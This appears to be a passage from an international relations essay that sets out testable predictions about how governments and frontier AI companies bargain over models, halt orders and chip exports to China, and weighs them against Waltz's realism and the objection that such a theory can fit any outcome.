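1. A great power will cut itself off from a frontier developer only when a competitor offers a comparable model. The Pentagon dropped Claude when it had other suppliers, while the National Security Agency reportedly adopted Mythos, for which there was no obvious substitute. It would count against this if a government gave up, for six months or more, a model that its own agencies considered essential and unmatched.
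2. Governments will stop companies much faster than they make them produce anything. A developer will obey a lawful order to halt an activity within a month. A demand for new work that it openly opposes will take more than six months or fail. A developer that defied a halt order for longer and stayed in business would count against the prediction, as would one that a government forced to build a new frontier capability within six months.
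3. American policy on selling chips to China will keep changing when the officials or lobbyists behind it change, even if the gap between the two countries' best models stays about the same. The prediction fails if, over five years, the major changes follow movements in that gap and a new administration or a successful lobbying campaign makes no difference.
4. Withholding a model will keep its skills from small groups for about a year at most, provided that the leading Chinese developers go on publishing their weights. If they do and an important capability still remains exclusive to closed models for two years, the prediction is wrong.

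Waltz's theory is compatible with the second and fourth predictions but gives no particular reason to expect them. The third best distinguishes the two accounts, because under a theory based on relative power, lasting changes in policy should follow changes in power. The first is harder to use as a test in practice, because a realist could also expect a government to keep a weapon it needs. The realist would disagree with this account only about whether the company can use that need to obtain better terms.

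### The objection that the theory could fit anything

Adding actors and variables to a theory may let it explain any outcome afterward without helping to predict one. If six variables can each be high or low, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but only a handful of well-documented disputes between governments and technology companies to compare with them. After a wrong forecast, an analyst could nearly always blame some variable that differed from earlier cases.

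Waltz thought theories gain explanatory power by leaving things out. In his own theory, anarchy and two great powers are enough to suggest that Washington will try to hold back Chinese AI and that Beijing will spend heavily to avoid depending on American chips. Both have happened, and both could be expected without knowing anything about Huang. Adding his lobbying, the Treasury's role and Nvidia's order book makes the account more complete, but a historian could add these details without a theory.

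A list of seven requirements is open to an objection that realists have met before. In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999), Jeffrey Legro and Moravcsik argued that realists who kept adding domestic politics and perceptions had made realism hard to distinguish from its rivals. In *Leaving Theory Behind* (2013), Mearsheimer and Walt criticised colleagues who test one hypothesis after another without a theory of why the variables should be connected.

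The world may also be too complicated for this kind of forecasting. In *The Future of International Relations Theory?*, Drezner considers the view that the global economy has become a complex adaptive system, whose behaviour can't be worked out from its parts. Complexity theory might describe such a system without predicting much. Drezner mentions one possible conclusion, that theories of international politics should be more modest about prediction. If that is right, adding actors to a theory could make it more accurate about the past without improving its forecasts.

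The three questions about when a theory of states is enough partly limit the analyst's freedom to add variables. Asked in order, they lead to only four possible results, and in three of them ordinary great-power theory is enough. The analyst adds the extra variables only when a company is hard to replace, has different goals from the state and isn't fully under the state's control. But someone has to record the answers before the dispute, because answers filled in afterwards could fit any outcome.

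Most of these requirements concern how long a government and a company can each manage without the other. A government with another supplier can wait, and so can a company with plenty of other customers. Diffusion shortens the time a developer is hard to replace, and a legal order can shorten the time a company can hold out. The theory's core claim is therefore that the side able to wait longer should get better terms. This claim doesn't explain what the two sides want, and it explains little about criminal gangs, which don't bargain with governments.

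Simplicity is also less of an advantage when the simple theory doesn't predict the outcome in question. Great-power theory could fit a government AI laboratory in 2026 or the lack of one, and American chip sales to China or a ban on them. Its successes concern the broad rivalry, which it can explain without including companies. On narrower questions, such as who can use a new model this year, a longer theory that includes non-state actors at least makes predictions that could be wrong.

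But there isn't yet much reason to be confident in the theory. The first two predictions come from the same cases that suggested it, so those cases can't also confirm it. The third may take several administrations to test. People could disagree about what counts as "essential", "comparable" or "openly opposes", so independent judges would have to apply these terms. No version of the theory could have forecast Huang's resignation, and it would have been little use in November to anyone who needed to know what Nvidia would do that week. The reply therefore answers the objection that the theory could fit any outcome, but only if people write down their answers in advance. We don't yet know whether the theory forecasts better than Waltz's, because nobody has tried it on a dispute whose result they didn't already know.
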